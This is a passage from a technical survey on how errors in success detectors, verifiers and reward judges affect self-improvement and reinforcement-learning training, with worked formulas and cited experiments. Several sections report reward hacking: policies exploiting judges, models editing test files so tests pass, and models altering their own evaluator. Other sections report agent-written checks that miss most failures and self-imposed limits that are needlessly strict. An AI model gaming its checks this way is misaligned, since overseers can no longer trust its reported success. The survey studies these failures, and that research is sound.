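and always wrong if $p$ is above it. Rearranging $p < p_\star$ gives $p \cdot \text{FPR} < (1-p) \cdot \text{TPR}$, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples. The condition is therefore a precision above 50%. For a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the breakdown point is 0.9, so the filter can rescue data in which almost nine labels in ten are wrong.

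The threshold is exactly 50% because there are only two labels, so each example has only one possible wrong label. If wrong answers are spread over many possibilities, the right answer may still be the most common one at a lower precision. The team's experiment with matrices fits this idea. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, and 20.2% of its predictions were within 1% of the true values. They then filtered its predictions with a verifier that kept every correct one and a chosen share of the wrong ones, and trained new models on the predictions that remained.

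Without filtering, the new model was worse than the generator even with 10 million examples. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy was nearly double the generator's. The new model began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to an FPR of 54%. At the generator's accuracy, only about 32% of the examples such a verifier accepts are correct. The theory predicts that the breakdown point equals the generator's error rate, and Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to that value. But the error rate was about 0.80, and a breakdown point of 0.80 would require an FPR of 25%. The verifier could therefore be much worse than the theory suggests and still produce a model that beats the generator.

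In one of their simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more. A stronger model was also not always a better verifier. They had Llama-2 write news summaries and kept the ones that were most predictable to the model acting as verifier. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries, was about as useful as random selection, while selection by Llama-2 itself produced a model better than the original. These experiments covered one round of selection, so they don't show whether errors build up over several rounds.

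### The error avalanche

Errors can build up quickly when each round depends on answers from the previous one. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on correctly answered sums up to 10 digits long. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, and they continued training it on those answers and all the earlier data. At first they did not filter the answers, which is equivalent to using a detector that accepts everything.

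The model's accuracy began to fall after a few rounds. Mistakes in the answers to $n$-digit sums made the next model less accurate on sums with $n+1$ digits, so its answers were even worse training data. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It does not always happen when wrong answers are left unfiltered. When the researchers wrote the numbers backwards, with the ones digit first, addition became easier for the model, and it progressed from 16 digits to 100 with almost no errors.

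To find out how much error a model could tolerate, researchers took one that had completed eight rounds of backwards addition and replaced some of its answers to 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well after training on a batch in which 80% of these answers were random. It also trained on the original correct sums and on earlier, mostly accurate batches, so this result doesn't mean that 80% of all its training data could be wrong.

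Errors that resembled the model's own mistakes did more damage than random numbers. The researchers dropped digits from the labels or changed digits by one, after either round 5 or round 20, and then trained for five more rounds. Accuracy collapsed once the share of these errors passed a threshold. The threshold was lower than for random numbers and higher at round 20 than at round 5, so no single error rate predicts a collapse. The model's real mistakes were also more harmful than random labels of similar accuracy. This is probably because the model can learn a consistent error, such as dropping a digit, while random answers share no pattern.

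The model became less accurate over time on the particular sums it had answered wrongly in training, although it could still learn longer sums by treating the wrong answers as exceptions. Among models that started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, those that trained on more of their own answers did worse.

Even a crude filter could keep errors from compounding from one training round to the next. In ordinary addition, many wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. After 60 rounds, the model was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

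For multiplication, they trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training data for five-digit by six-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%, which in the odds formula is equivalent to a detector with a TPR/FPR of about 31. The vote can't catch a mistake that four models share. It worked less well when all five models trained on the same self-generated answers, perhaps because they then made more of the same mistakes.

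### Blind spots in practice

In a maze experiment from the same study, sustained improvement depended on which failures the filter missed. The models had to write the shortest path between two points, and their answers were filtered by checks that applied their criteria without error. One check tested whether every move followed an open connection, and another tested only whether the path ended in the right place. The second check accepts paths that jump between unconnected points, and it was much less effective at sustaining improvement.

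A filter that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem has a similar weakness. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) argues that such a filter keeps solutions in which several mistakes cancel out. According to the paper, checking the reasoning as well keeps training stable for more rounds. Flawed reasoning can therefore affect later rounds even if the designer only wants correct answers.

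Zhou and colleagues also ran three rounds of filtered imitation on a harder programming task, writing a complete video game from a short description. The filter kept games that started without errors. The share of new games that started without errors rose from 8.8% before training to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% after the three rounds, and three further seeds gave similar results. A laxer check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, though only 73 started without errors. Its TPR/FPR was almost 1, so the odds formula predicts no improvement, and after one round with this check the rate was 8.6%.

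A game can start without errors and still ignore the description. According to a separate language-model judge that was not used in training, the share of games that both started and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The share that started but did not follow the description rose faster, from about 4% to 28%, and the filter could not reject these failures. These shares are approximate because the judge may have made mistakes.

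Some systems replace rejected answers instead of discarding them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a loop in which a cheap language model answers questions, a stronger one checks the answers, and a teacher model rewrites the rejected ones. The cheap model then trains on the corrections. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts never enters training, so nothing corrects it directly. In theory, the error rate settles near the initial error rate times the share of errors that the verifier accepts. With the numbers from the blind-spot calculation, this would be 0.70 × 5/70, or 5%. Filtered imitation would leave 14%, because discarding the rejected attempts makes the accepted failures a larger share of those that remain.

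Rajput and colleagues confirmed this limit only in a synthetic study. With real language models, training on the corrections made the cheap model worse, so the experiments could not test the limit. They did show how a blind spot can hide a decline. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems, the verifier's reported error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true error rate stayed near 13%. The run used only one seed, so the exact path is uncertain, but the gap between reported and true error is too large to dismiss as noise.

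Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They report that when a model repeatedly revises an answer using a verifier's feedback, the verifier's scores rise while accuracy stagnates. In the blind-spot calculation, likewise, the acceptance rate is 100% after one round but the success rate stays at 86%.

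## Why detectors become less accurate as the agent improves

A detector's error rates depend on the attempts it judges. Training changes the policy and therefore the attempts, so the rates can rise even if the detector stays the same. The policy may reach situations that were missing from the detector's training data, and its remaining failures may look more like successes. A detector built from the agent itself also tends to share the agent's mistakes.

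Gupta and Joshi conclude that learned and self-generated detectors lose accuracy as the policy changes, but they only hypothesize that the same is true of checkers that use an answer key.

### Attempts unlike the training data

Suppose a detector for peg insertion was trained on recordings in which the arm either inserts the peg or misses the hole completely. If the policy later learns to wedge the peg into the hole at an angle, the detector may classify the attempt as a success because its training data contains nothing like it. It may also classify a new technique that works as a failure. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy not to use that technique, even though practice is supposed to produce such discoveries.

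On a real robot, the detector's input images can change even if the policy doesn't. Luo and colleagues note in their review of self-improving robots that practice moves objects, wears down grippers and lets calibration drift.

Gupta and Joshi cite two measurements made during training. In one, a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. In the other, a weak language-model judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the policy newly earned credit for, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Neither result shows whether the errors came from unfamiliar attempts or from exploitation, because a policy that learns a trick also produces attempts that are new to the detector.

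Drift is not inevitable, either. In Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests, the share of false positives did not grow during training.

### Failures that look like successes

A policy usually stops making obvious mistakes before subtle ones. Suppose that 80 of a robot's first 100 failures are obvious and the detector accepts 2% of them, while the other 20 are near misses and it accepts half. Its false-positive rate is then 11.6%. If training eliminates 90% of the obvious failures but only half of the near misses, 8 obvious failures and 10 near misses remain, and the false-positive rate rises to 28.7%. The rate rises because near misses now make up a larger share of the failures. The detector would still classify each attempt the same way, and the policy isn't exploiting the detector, because both kinds of failure have become rarer.

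Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern in language models. They had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without an answer key. To compare the models fairly, they measured how often the judges rejected wrong answers using only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

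Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, had a false-positive rate of 32% on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those from Qwen3-32B. The judges accepted more than 70% of correct answers in most cases, and the share approached 100% for the strongest models.

Overall accuracy can hide this decline. The table below uses the measured false-positive rates, but the success rates and true-positive rates are invented for illustration.

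| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
| TPR (assumed) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| FPR (measured) | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| J | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 77% | 83% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |

The judge is right more often about the stronger model because that model produces more correct answers for it to accept. But J falls by more than two thirds, which removes most of the signal for further improvement. A judge that rejects only 17% of wrong answers can't have a J above 0.17, even if it accepts every correct one.

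Detectors seem to become less accurate because stronger models fail differently. In the examples Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Another language model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

GPT-4o was a better judge for filtering answers from weak models than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank on answers from stronger models because both judges missed more errors. Newer judges may do better, since all the models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

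These measurements compare finished models of different sizes and from different developers, not one model at different points in training. They show that stronger models can make mistakes that are harder to notice, but not how quickly a single model's mistakes change as it improves.

### A judge with the same blind spots

A model that judges its own work probably also produces false positives by repeating its mistakes. The judges in *Variation in Verification* often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. When the policy and the judge are the same model, it can make the same mistake in both solutions, and the judge then accepts the wrong answer because the two agree.

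Using a different model as the judge may not fully solve this, because different models also share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

Majority voting is the extreme case of a detector built from the agent. The policy answers a question several times, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and compared the rewards with the true answers throughout training. On competition problems, the model at first matched or outperformed one trained with true answers. Later, the measured reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the model's scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that reward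 accuracy in one majority-vote run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

The voting rule can become less accurate even if the rule itself stays the same. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 15% of the time, one popular wrong answer 20% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the remaining 65%. The vote accepts the popular wrong answer and rejects everything else, so it is right about the 65% of attempts with scattered answers and wrong about the other 35%. Training then makes the popular answer more common. Once the model always gives that answer, the vote accepts every attempt and is always wrong.

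He and colleagues derive how this convergence works. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new share $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor whether it is right or wrong. Real updates produce only part of this growth, but the majority answer's share can still rise quickly. On one problem, it rose from 18% at step 5 to 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50.

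If each problem's majority answer stayed the same, reward accuracy would settle at the share of problems where that answer was right, which can be far below its starting level. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were correct because most wrong answers were scattered and did not match the majority answer.

Some models did worse than this argument predicts. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. These models presumably had some correct majority answers at the start, so many of those must have become wrong during training, whereas the derivation assumes that they stay correct. A version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

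Training remained stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model memorises a small set without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In one test with 32 problems, almost every majority answer was wrong, yet the model still improved on other problems. A detector's accuracy on the training problems therefore doesn't always predict what the policy learns. In larger runs, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found.

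### When a model can judge better than it performs

Self-judgment can work if judging a solution is easier than producing one. Integration is an example from He and colleagues, who cite Song and colleagues (2024), among others, for this idea. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can check a proposed formula numerically at a few points.

The difference between a model's ability to judge and its ability to perform is known as the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to ask how much the success rate rises when the judge discards the attempts it rejects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues call this the verification gain and average it over problems. For a policy with success rate $s$, it is

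$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - s = \frac{s(1-s)\,J}{s\,\text{TPR}+(1-s)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The gain is positive only if J is positive and the policy both succeeds and fails some of the time. One round of exact copying could raise the success rate by at most this amount. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the gain is 40 points at a success rate of 50% but only 8.8 points at 90%, because there are fewer failures to remove. If the FPR has also risen to 0.5 by then, the gain at 90% is only 4.2 points.

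Zhou, Xu and colleagues found the largest gains from filtering for models of weak to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was only 2.5 points.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging solutions. This was true for problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, equivalent to a J of 0.30, even for the strongest judges. Checking a solution to these problems may be no easier than finding one, in which case a judge that can't solve a problem also can't tell whether someone else has.

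A model can judge a task better than it performs it when checking a solution is much simpler than producing one, or when the judge has information that the policy lacked. Running a program, for example, can reveal an error that its author overlooked. Checking whether a robot has inserted a peg may likewise be easier than planning the movement, if the camera can see the bottom of the hole.

He et al. tested self-judgment on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking an answer takes only arithmetic and is easier than searching for one. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles, with their own verdicts as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true success rate rose throughout, unlike in the runs with majority voting.

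An accuracy only somewhat above 0.5 is unimpressive, and the result depended on how well the model could follow instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two judge prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to more than 80%.

He et al. argue that compilers and proof checkers do not become less reliable as the policy improves. This is true for the rules these programs apply, but those rules may not cover everything the designer wants. If a policy moves towards programs whose bugs the tests miss, the false-positive rate rises even though the checker has not changed.

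### Freezing or updating the detector

A frozen detector judges the same attempt the same way throughout training, which makes its measured success rates easier to compare over time. But its blind spots are never corrected, so the policy has the whole run to find them, and the detector is never trained on new kinds of attempts.

Updating the detector can correct old errors, but it requires new labels. If those labels are the detector's own verdicts, its false positives become training examples of success, and its confidence in them increases. The detector may also stop recognizing failures that the policy no longer makes, and then accept them if they return. Because updates change which attempts the detector accepts, the acceptance rate may rise even if the agent has not improved.

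Few studies directly compare a frozen scorer with one that is updated during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison that used self-certainty, a reward for making confident predictions, as the score. When a frozen copy of the model was the scorer, the policy began to exploit it near step 100. When the current model was the scorer, training remained stable for 150 steps. Longer runs elsewhere also collapsed with self-certainty, so updating the scorer may only have delayed the problem. Confidence is also a poor measure of success, and the comparison is weak evidence about a classifier that people regularly retrain on newly labelled attempts.

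The source of the labels probably matters more than how often the detector changes. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a language-model verifier that improves its own written instructions for checking work. In each round, the verifier reads its failures on development tasks along with feedback from an external grader, then proposes new sets of instructions. The best set replaces the current one only if it scores at least as well on those tasks. One resulting instruction is to read the period in a growth-rate label and check that the spreadsheet formula uses the matching columns.

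This process raised scores on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another when it started with no instructions, and by 6.8 and 3.7 points when it started with human-written instructions. These gains depend on the external grader, which can expose mistakes that the verifier would not have found itself. But the experiment did not train a policy against the verifier, so it doesn't show whether the improved checks would stay accurate under such training.

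### Detectors that agents write for themselves

Some agents now write their own checks as code. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write programs that play video games, manage computing capacity or compile reports. The agents revised each program until it scored highly. They also had to write checks that would raise an alarm if an assumption behind the program stopped holding.

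The researchers then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. Like an improvement in the policy, a change in the environment means the detector has to judge situations that were absent when the agent built it. The table shows the share of failures for which programs written by the coding agent Codex raised no alarm. The last column gives the result for a simple rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number.

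| Task | Failing cases | Missed by the agent's checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Managing computing capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld, daily reports from app data | 28 | 89% | – |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The simple rule has no result for AppWorld because the program there can't observe whether its report is correct. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the study, so the failures are less varied than the total might imply.

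Over three generations of the programs that managed computing capacity, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 95% to 79% and then to 64%, which was still most of them. The process kept a new version only if it performed the task better, so it did not reward better checks.

Codex wrote much better checks when Cao and colleagues told it that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back to repair the program. With new programs, the share of failures that its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Checks written by three open models given the same information still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

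The missed alarms mattered because Codex could have repaired most of the failures. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 unreported failures tested in Seaquest and all 92 in the capacity and report tasks.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even worse self-written detector. The paper studies language-model agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one simulated experiment, the agent received no task or judge, so it explored scenes, invented its own practice tasks and had to build its own success detector. It received the real instruction only after this, and then wrote a final program.

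In the first session of one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 built a verifier for object placement and calibrated it on 16 episodes. Only three were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so the sample had no example of an object moved to the wrong place. Even if the three failures had been chosen at random, a verifier that correctly rejected all of them could still have a false-positive rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

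The verifier accepted 699 attempts, of which 91% had failed, giving it a precision of 0.09. The robot also used the verifier's verdict to decide when to stop, and 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session.

This run ended with a success rate of 4.6%. Two runs with the same setup but without that verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The verifier plausibly caused much of the difference, because it repeatedly ended attempts that the robot could have continued. Three runs are too few to tell how much, especially since the two without it differed by 8.1 points.

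Practice can also hide weaknesses when an external judge scores the attempts. On real robots, Wang and colleagues had an outside evaluator judge each attempt and usually stopped practice after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten test scenes, and two succeeded on only four. The agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. When Opus 5 practiced pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of its 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. Such practice would provide few hard cases for calibrating a detector.

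Agents also saved beliefs that were too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed tests on the real robots. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen, typically after a single incident during practice. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, limited the arm's reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres. The program failed on both test scenes beyond its limit. Because it never tried to reach further, it could not collect evidence that the limit was wrong.

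## Why noisy rewards make training runs differ

Two runs with the same detector, starting policy and settings can produce agents of very different quality. Detector errors add to these differences. Random errors weaken the learning signal, so chance has more influence on how much each agent improves. Exploitable false positives can also make runs diverge, because some agents learn to trigger them early in training and others never do.

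### Differences that exist without detector errors

A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the tasks and which of several likely actions the policy takes. Changing the seed changes the result even if every verdict is correct. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how much its behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. The results differed more between seeds than between the two rewards.

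Part of the measured spread between training runs comes from testing. A robot with a 50% chance of success on each trial will usually score between 40% and 60% in a test of 100 trials. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measures this variation by testing the same trained weights more than once. Only the remaining variation between seeds reflects differences in what the agents learned.

### Why a weaker signal needs more attempts

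Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the detector flips each verdict with probability $p$, so $J = 1-2p$. The detector still accepts half of the attempts, whatever $p$ is. After training subtracts the average, every attempt scores +½ or −½, as it would with a perfect detector. Flips therefore reverse the direction of some attempts' pushes on the policy but don't change their size.

Write $g$ for the change that would make an attempt more likely and $a$ for its correct score, so that a perfect detector contributes $ag$ to the update. With flips, the contribution is $\varepsilon a g$, where $\varepsilon$ is −1 with probability $p$ and +1 otherwise. The average of $\varepsilon$ is $J$, and its square is always 1, so

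$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon a g] = J\,\mathbb{E}[ag], \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\varepsilon a g|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|ag|^2.$$

Let $m$ be the length of the average push $\mathbb{E}[ag]$ and $s$ the typical size of a single push. In a large network $m$ is usually much smaller than $s$, because single attempts push in many unrelated directions. Averaging $N$ attempts then leaves a random error of about $s/\sqrt{N}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

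$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{J\,m\,\sqrt{N}}{s}.$$

To keep this ratio constant as $J$ falls, $N$ has to grow in proportion to $1/J^2$.

| Verdicts flipped | J | Attempts needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio | Random variation relative to progress, with the same number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
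| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 5 times |

The last column shows why random seeds matter more when rewards are noisy. If the number of attempts stays the same, noise shrinks the expected progress by a factor of $J$ but doesn't shrink the random part of the update, so chance accounts for more of the difference between runs.

A success rate of one half is a favourable case. At other success rates, the number of attempts also grows with the variance of the verdicts, and the factor becomes $\tilde\sigma^2/(J^2\sigma^2)$. If only 5% of attempts succeed, flipping 20% of verdicts raises the acceptance rate to 23%, and the policy needs about 10 times as many attempts, compared with 2.8 times at a success rate of one half.

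Random variation in the policy doesn't always appear in its scores. A run that is slightly ahead scores noticeably higher while the learning curve is steep, but the differences mostly disappear once every run has levelled off near the same ceiling. Random errors should therefore widen the spread in scores mainly when they slow learning so much that the runs are still improving or drifting when training ends.

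### What the seed intervals can exclude

Plesner and colleagues measured this spread in the most detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems with three to six seeds per setting, flipping the results of whole groups of attempts. The table gives the average score of two late checkpoints, on a scale where 100 means passing every test.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Change from no flips | 95% confidence interval |
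|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.4 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 3.1 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.9 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With 10–20% of groups flipped, the intervals include both no loss and an average loss of 2 points, but exclude a loss of much more than 3 points. At 30%, the interval includes both no loss and a loss of 4 points. The interval excludes zero only at 40%. These intervals cover only variation between seeds on the same 90 test problems, so they would be wider if they also covered the choice of problems.

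The spread between runs doesn't visibly grow until 40% of groups are flipped. This fits the idea that runs with less noise had nearly levelled off, but the evidence is weak because four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. Only the spread at 50% is clearly larger than the spread without flips.

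At 50% noise, the interval runs from a loss of more than 100 points, which is impossible, to a slight gain, because the four runs ended far apart. Their average was 0.355 and their standard deviation was 0.339, so at least one run must have scored above 0.487, the untrained model's average, and at least one below 0.19. J is 0 at this noise level, and the model of Rad and colleagues predicts this kind of drift with no consistent direction.

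### When runs fork

An exploitable false positive can split runs even if the detector is accurate on everything else. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain trick once in 23,000 attempts, and each training step uses 256 attempts. The first 20 steps contain 5,120 attempts, so the chance that the trick appears in them is

$$1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{23{,}000}\right)^{5{,}120} \approx 20\%.$$

A trick that appears in the first 20 steps, while real successes are rare, is more likely to take over than one that appears later. Suppose the trick appears that early in 20% of runs, and that all of those runs end with a success rate of 0% while the rest reach 80%. The average over many runs is then 64%, although no single run ends at that rate.

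More attempts per step make the outcome worse here, although they would strengthen a weak signal. With 2,560 attempts per step, the chance of finding the trick in the first 20 steps rises to 89%. Most runs would then collapse, so their results would differ less.

Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in which a language model was trained on competition mathematics using a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. Training collapsed with 5 of 10 seeds, mostly within about 170 steps. Ten runs are too few to estimate the collapse rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. The survey also reports a mean of 655 false positives per run during training and a median of 168, over ten seeds. The five runs with the most false positives must therefore have produced at least 87% of the total.

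Some differences between runs may be differences in timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen models on programming problems whose tests had a loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited it. They ran eight training setups with ten seeds each, then repeatedly split each setup's ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset differed between the two groups by 24% on average. Rankings of the eight setups by onset agreed only moderately between groups, with a correlation of 0.67. Even five runs per setup therefore give only a rough estimate of when exploitation starts, and one run per setup can easily put two setups in the wrong order.

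If the median run starts exploiting the loophole around step 200, a study that stops there will report that about half of its runs are clean, although many of those might have started soon afterwards. Within a run, a model can also abandon a trick and return to it later. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models could alter their own evaluator. Early attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

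A training run can score low even if the policy hasn't exploited errors in the success detector. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds in an experiment that did not involve reward noise. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which the paper interprets as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show why a noisy-reward experiment also needs several runs with correct rewards.

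### Variation between models is a different question

Different models can also respond differently to the same loophole, which is easy to mistake for variation between seeds. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by editing either file so that the test passed. A separate check against the original puzzle recorded real success but did not affect the reward.

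The researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained the models that had not exploited the test to copy about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B now exploited the test in 80–90% of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did, and two smaller models did so in less than 20% of attempts.

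These results compare different models, so they don't show how often the same model would behave the same way with a different seed. If every model had a 25% chance of finding the exploit in any run, we would expect two out of eight to find it, and the differences between models would be due to chance alone.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, as another experiment shows. Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of copied solutions at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. In all three models they tested, exploitation rose most slowly when the share was 5%, and started earlier at 10% and 20%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models that had mostly not exploited the test before, eventually did so in about 80% of attempts at every share. The starting policy therefore affects how likely a run is to fork, as the trick's initial frequency did in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues.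 Measuring how much still depends on chance requires repeated runs from the same starting policy.

### How many seeds an experiment needs

If 20% of runs collapse, the chance that none of three runs with different seeds collapses is 0.8³, or 51%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 14 seeds, the smallest $n$ for which $0.8^n \le 0.05$.

| True collapse rate | Missed by 3 seeds | Missed by 5 seeds | Missed by 10 seeds | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing one |
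|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

By the same calculation, a few runs without a collapse don't show that collapse is rare. If none of three runs collapses, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, and ten runs without a collapse only lower this limit to 26%. Comparing two detectors is even harder. If five of ten runs collapse with one detector and one of ten with another, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

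Measuring a small change in the average takes a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two conditions needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures that match this formula. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes about 99. The paper warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run in this formula, because that doesn't measure how much separate runs differ.

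The programming runs of Plesner and colleagues had a smaller standard deviation, about 1.4 points, but detecting a 1-point loss would still take about 31 runs per condition. At roughly 64 GPU-hours per run, that is about 2,000 GPU-hours for each noise level.

Running a few more seeds improves an estimate of average performance much more than it improves the chance of seeing a rare collapse. In *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the average confidence interval shrank by more than half when going from two seeds to three, then by nearly half from three to five. Further seeds added little on most tasks. But if 20% of runs collapse, a set of five seeds will contain no collapses about a third of the time.

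### Few studies measure the spread

Few experiments seem to vary the amount of reward noise and also report how much runs differ. Rad and colleagues ran each setting five times and plotted confidence bands, and Plesner and colleagues used up to six seeds. Both studies trained language models to write code and used random errors, so neither measured how often runs split toward different outcomes.

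Older work on reinforcement learning added random amounts to the reward, which is a different kind of error from a success detector's wrong verdict. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added this noise to the scores of Atari games and averaged three seeds per setting. *MDP Playground* (2019) added it in small artificial tasks and found that agents still made progress when the noise had the same scale as the reward. Both papers show that agents can learn despite random noise, but three seeds give little information about how much training runs differ.

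The time needed to repeat training runs is a serious obstacle on real robots. The peg-inserting arm of Sharma and colleagues practised for 10 to 30 hours, so 14 runs would take 140 to 420 hours. The evidence shows that forks happen, but not how common they are for most detectors or on robots.

### Reporting runs that may have split

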